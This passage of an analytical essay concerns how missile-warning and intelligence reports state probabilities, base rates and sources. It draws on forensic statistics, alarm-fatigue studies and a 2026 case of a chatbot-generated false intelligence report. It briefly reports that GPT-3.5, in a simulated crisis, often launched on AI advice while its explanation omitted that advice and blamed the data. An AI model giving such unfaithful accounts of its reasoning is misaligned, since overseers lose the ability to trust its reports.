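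In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US standards institute NIST, argue that a likelihood ratio depends on the expert's modeling choices, so a juror has no reason to accept it as fact. They say the expert should show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. In a 2010 case about a shoe print, English judges objected to weak data and ruled that an expert should not use a likelihood ratio formula without a firm statistical basis.

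Jurors also respond unevenly to different ways of stating the strength of evidence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 people a mock case with either DNA or shoe print evidence. For DNA, verdicts varied with the strength of the evidence whether the expert gave the chance of a random match, a likelihood ratio or a verbal equivalent. For the shoe print, they did so only when the expert gave the chance of a random match. People apparently trusted DNA in advance and needed more help with a less familiar kind of evidence. Most people who receive a missile alarm will also be unfamiliar with the evidence behind it and need that help.

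Older laboratory work suggests that people would also multiply badly. The psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags and gets 8 red ones. The probability that they came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people answered between 70% and 80%. With rare events, people tend to make the opposite error and overlook the prior. A recipient given only a ratio of 52,000 could therefore overestimate or underestimate the probability of a real threat.

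Some critics prefer measured error rates. In 2016 a panel of science advisers to the US president reviewed two large tests of fingerprint examiners and calculated that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other. At those rates, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of at most 306 or 18, however rare the print. If a laboratory mixes up one DNA sample in 1,000, a match to a profile shared by one person in a billion has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000. A fault common to two sensors limits the value of the second sensor in the same way, so a missile report that quotes a very large ratio should list the failures that the ratio accounts for.

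The forensic rule of leaving the prior to the court suits a trial, where jurors hear all the other evidence and have days to weigh it. People responding to a missile warning can't do either, so it is better to give them a posterior along with the prior and likelihood ratios used to calculate it. A hurried reader can then use the posterior as it is, and a reader with better intelligence can change one input.

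### A specimen report

Suppose a satellite signals five launches from one inland base of a rival state. Three minutes later, the operator sends this report.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Chance of a real attack | About 1 in 500. Between 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 120, depending on the prior |
| Time left | If real, first impact in about 27 minutes |
| Prior | 1% a year, or 2 in 10 million for any ten minutes. Includes no new intelligence. Range tried: 0.02% to 4.3% a year |
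| Evidence for | One infrared satellite alarm, 52,000 times as likely in ten minutes with an attack as in ten without |
| Evidence against | Five missiles from one base, a pattern five times as likely in a fault as in an attack. The five is a judgment |
| No evidence either way | Radar shows nothing, but the missiles would still be below its horizon |
| Known faults that look the same | Sunlight on high clouds; test data on a live line. Neither ruled out |
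| Checks pending | Test schedule, 1 minute. Satellite's own picture, 2 minutes. Radar, 12 minutes |
| What radar would change | A detection raises the chance to about 8%. A clear screen lowers it to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Who or what produced this | Satellite software raised the alarm. No person has yet looked at the picture |

The central figure is the one given earlier for a lone alarm that looks implausible, assuming 10% of real strikes would also look implausible. The range comes from the lowest and highest of the earlier priors. It doesn't include uncertainty about the plausibility check, so the table marks the five as a judgment.

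The line about radar assumes that 2% of false alarms have a cause that would also fool the radar. Writing it in advance tells the recipient that the alarm would probably still be false after a radar detection. Officers who have already committed to the 8% figure will also find it harder to treat a detection as proof. The entry for "no evidence either way" guards against Petrov's error of taking reassurance from an empty radar screen too early.

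An operator could read the first two lines of the sample report aloud in ten seconds and send the rest to a screen. The report recommends no action because the right action depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which the sensor crew doesn't know. This is a disadvantage for a recipient who has forgotten the thresholds, so commanders could keep a list of responses and their thresholds beside the screen.

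The instruction has a different rule for theater warning. According to Hayes, it says that staff at the Missile Warning Center must use all available information to convey the true nature of an event, provide a "worst case" scenario and point out information they know to be false. The worst case is worth including if the report gives its probability, because a recipient may otherwise take it for the most likely case.

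### Too much trust in a reliable adviser

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, tested how people respond to a posterior from a machine. It put 113 people through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

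One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data but actually written by Tao. One of these groups saw sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while the other saw one with an absurdly high risk. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

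| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, reliable in practice | 31.4% |
| AI advice, one failure in practice | 9.1% |

These percentages match groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the main result compares 3 launches with 11. The threefold difference is therefore a rough estimate, and it has more than one possible cause. The AI gave a probability and a recommendation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and no group received the same advice from a human. Tao acknowledges that people might have followed a credible human adviser just as often.

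The assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants could already see, so people who treated it as fresh confirmation counted the same evidence twice. A line naming the data behind an assessment, like the last entry in the specimen, would at least let readers notice the overlap.

Participants' choices also show how people act on a reported probability when nobody has set a threshold. Across all the crises, they tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy launch above roughly 61%, although launching made sense only above 99% under the illustrative costs used earlier.

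Tao ran the same survey on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the AI's advice and described the warning data themselves as high-risk. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models' age doesn't affect the result for human participants, because Tao wrote the advice, though people may trust AI more or less now than they did then.

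One visible failure in practice removed the effect, and Tao recommends showing operators such failures in training. The result only partly supports this. In the fifth crisis the AI's advice was wrong, so ignoring it was correct. The experiment had no crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators looked calm, and people who had seen the AI fail might have ignored its correct warning too.

Operators could come to trust an assistant even more if they see it succeed for years instead of in four exercises. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton School study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

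### Neglect after false alarms

People who use a rare-event alarm usually learn to distrust it, because nearly every alarm they see is false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and told them that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students responded at close to the rate they were told, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were said to be real and three quarters when 75% were. The others answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

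If officers matched their response rate to a PPV of 1%, they would answer one alarm in 100. If they also could not tell which alarms were real, they would respond to only about 1% of attacks, even with a system that detected 99% of them. This is a long extrapolation from a laboratory result with students, who had little at stake, to professionals. American warning officers kept assessing sensor readings through thousands of harmless ones, but that was their main job, whereas the students' alarms interrupted another task.

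Hospital nurses hear many false alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days at a California hospital. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false. At a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and found that they took longer to respond when they had heard more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Busier shifts may have both more alarms and slower nurses, so needless alarms may not explain all of the delay.

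The best evidence on whether false alarms lead to more deaths comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes by the share of recent local warnings that had been false. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. Residents of areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, but the association is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

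A modest cut in false alarms will probably not restore trust in a threat classifier. Reducing the share of alarms that are false from 99% to 98% doubles the PPV, but users will hardly notice. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting result suggests that stating the low probability openly does more good. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, the false alarms are consistent with the label "1 in 100, check the other sensors", whereas the label "attack detected" is wrong 99 times, and users will remember those errors.

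### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

Reviewers can pay full attention and still miss real threats, because people search differently when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

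Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's ordinary workload over nine months, keeping cancers below 1% of cases. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing that many showed cancer, they missed 12%. However, an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in the area under the ROC curve.

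Both results can be right, because rarity seems mainly to make reviewers demand more evidence before reporting something, which moves them along the same ROC curve. Some of that shift is reasonable, since a faint sign is less likely to indicate a real case when real cases are rare. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and the reviewer hasn't allowed for that.

A reviewer's decision to clear a case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers miss 7% of real threats and rarely flag harmless cases, clearing a case divides the odds that it is a threat by about 14, but if they miss 30%, it divides those odds by only about 3. A report that includes "reviewed and dismissed" should also give the reviewers' miss rate, measured at the base rate they work with, because a test in which half the cases are real will understate it.

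Managers can raise the share of threats in reviewers' queues by filtering, as the Swedish screening program did when it sent only the highest-scoring cases to two readers. They can also plant known cases, as airport security agencies do by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If one flagged conversation in 1,000 is a real threat, a company would have to add about 110 planted ones per 1,000 to bring the share to 10%, which adds 11% to the work. Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted cases. A company can check for this by comparing how often reviewers catch planted threats with how often they catch real ones that came to light in some other way.

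### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, cites four sources who said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Some of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

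Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

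The story still relies on CNN's anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's article. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter also relies on public reports.

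The chatbot's answer was an alarm for a rare event, but nobody reported it as one. Suppose one manifest in 10,000 lists nuclear components, and a chatbot recognizes all of those but misreads one harmless manifest in 1,000 as nuclear. About 9% of the shipments it flagged would really be nuclear. If the ship was already under suspicion, with a 1 in 100 chance of carrying such cargo, the figure would be 91%. The officers planning the boarding didn't have the prior probability or the error rate, and the standard format made the claim seem as credible as ordinary intelligence work without adding any evidence.

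A statement of sources would have shown officials that a chatbot, and apparently no weapons specialist, had identified the cargo. They learned of the chatbot's role when they dug into the report, and the operation stopped. If this had been on the first page, someone could have checked the manifest before any aircraft took off. The check would have taken little effort, and skipping it risked an armed clash with China.

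The statement would not have corrected the mistake, and some readers would have overlooked it. Several of CNN's sources said that young analysts in particular tend to trust these tools uncritically. A general label such as "prepared with AI" would soon lose its value, because the Pentagon is pressing for AI in nearly all its work and the label would appear on accurate and false reports alike. A useful statement would be specific: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest. No specialist has checked the identification."

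The intelligence community already had a standard for citing open-source and commercial information, dated December 2, 2024. Federal News Network reports that it covers AI-generated reporting, including the output of generative AI, and calls for agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. It is unclear whether the standard applied to this report, because the report also drew on secret intercepts and came from a military command. A report could also cite the chatbot correctly and still be wrong about the cargo, and officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

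The senators want standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can ensure that, because some errors will always occur, as Strategic Command's instruction accepts for false reports. Requiring analysts to mark each claim as checked or unchecked is less ambitious, but an inspector could tell whether they had complied.

### Cancelling a false report

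Once a false report has gone out, the correction has to reach everyone who received it. Strategic Command's instruction on theater warning, as quoted by Hayes, defines a false report as one that fails the criteria for release or describes an event that did not occur. The unit responsible must immediately send a cancellation as a data message, then open the same voice conference that carried the original warning and announce the cancellation there. If a unit reports one real missile twice under different track numbers, it cancels one of the two messages and confirms the valid one by voice. If a system fault is causing the errors, the unit must stop further false data from going out, if necessary by shutting off its own transmissions until someone fixes the fault.

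In the voice conference, the unit calls on each participant in turn for both warnings and cancellations. When one fails to acknowledge, the unit reports "Nothing Heard", moves on, and normally tries another line. After a cancellation, the sender therefore knows who may still believe the alarm. An intelligence report that has spread by message across the military has no equivalent roll call, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists a policy on revised and recalled intelligence products.

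In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to send a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice, to prevent false releases. One operator can do both. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to a single action, which saves a moment but removes a safeguard when a false message would be most dangerous.

Asking an operator to confirm an alert prevents accidental clicks, but it doesn't help when the operator believes the alarm is real. On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill with a recorded message that began with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real and clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation, sending an alert to phones across the state that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to seek shelter. Officials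 knew within minutes that the alert was false, but the correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the alert. Federal investigators found that the agency had no cancellation message ready and had to write one.

Preparing the cancellation in advance, for the same channels and recipients as the alarm, would have removed most of that delay. A cancellation can also be wrong, because an officer can cancel a real warning by mistake and an attacker could send a false cancellation. Even a correct one can be ambiguous, since the instruction's definition also requires a unit to cancel a report of a real launch that failed the release criteria. A cancellation should therefore say whether the missile never existed, a real one fell outside the criteria, or the message was a duplicate. It should also name the check that settled the matter, so that recipients can compare it with their own sensor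 data.
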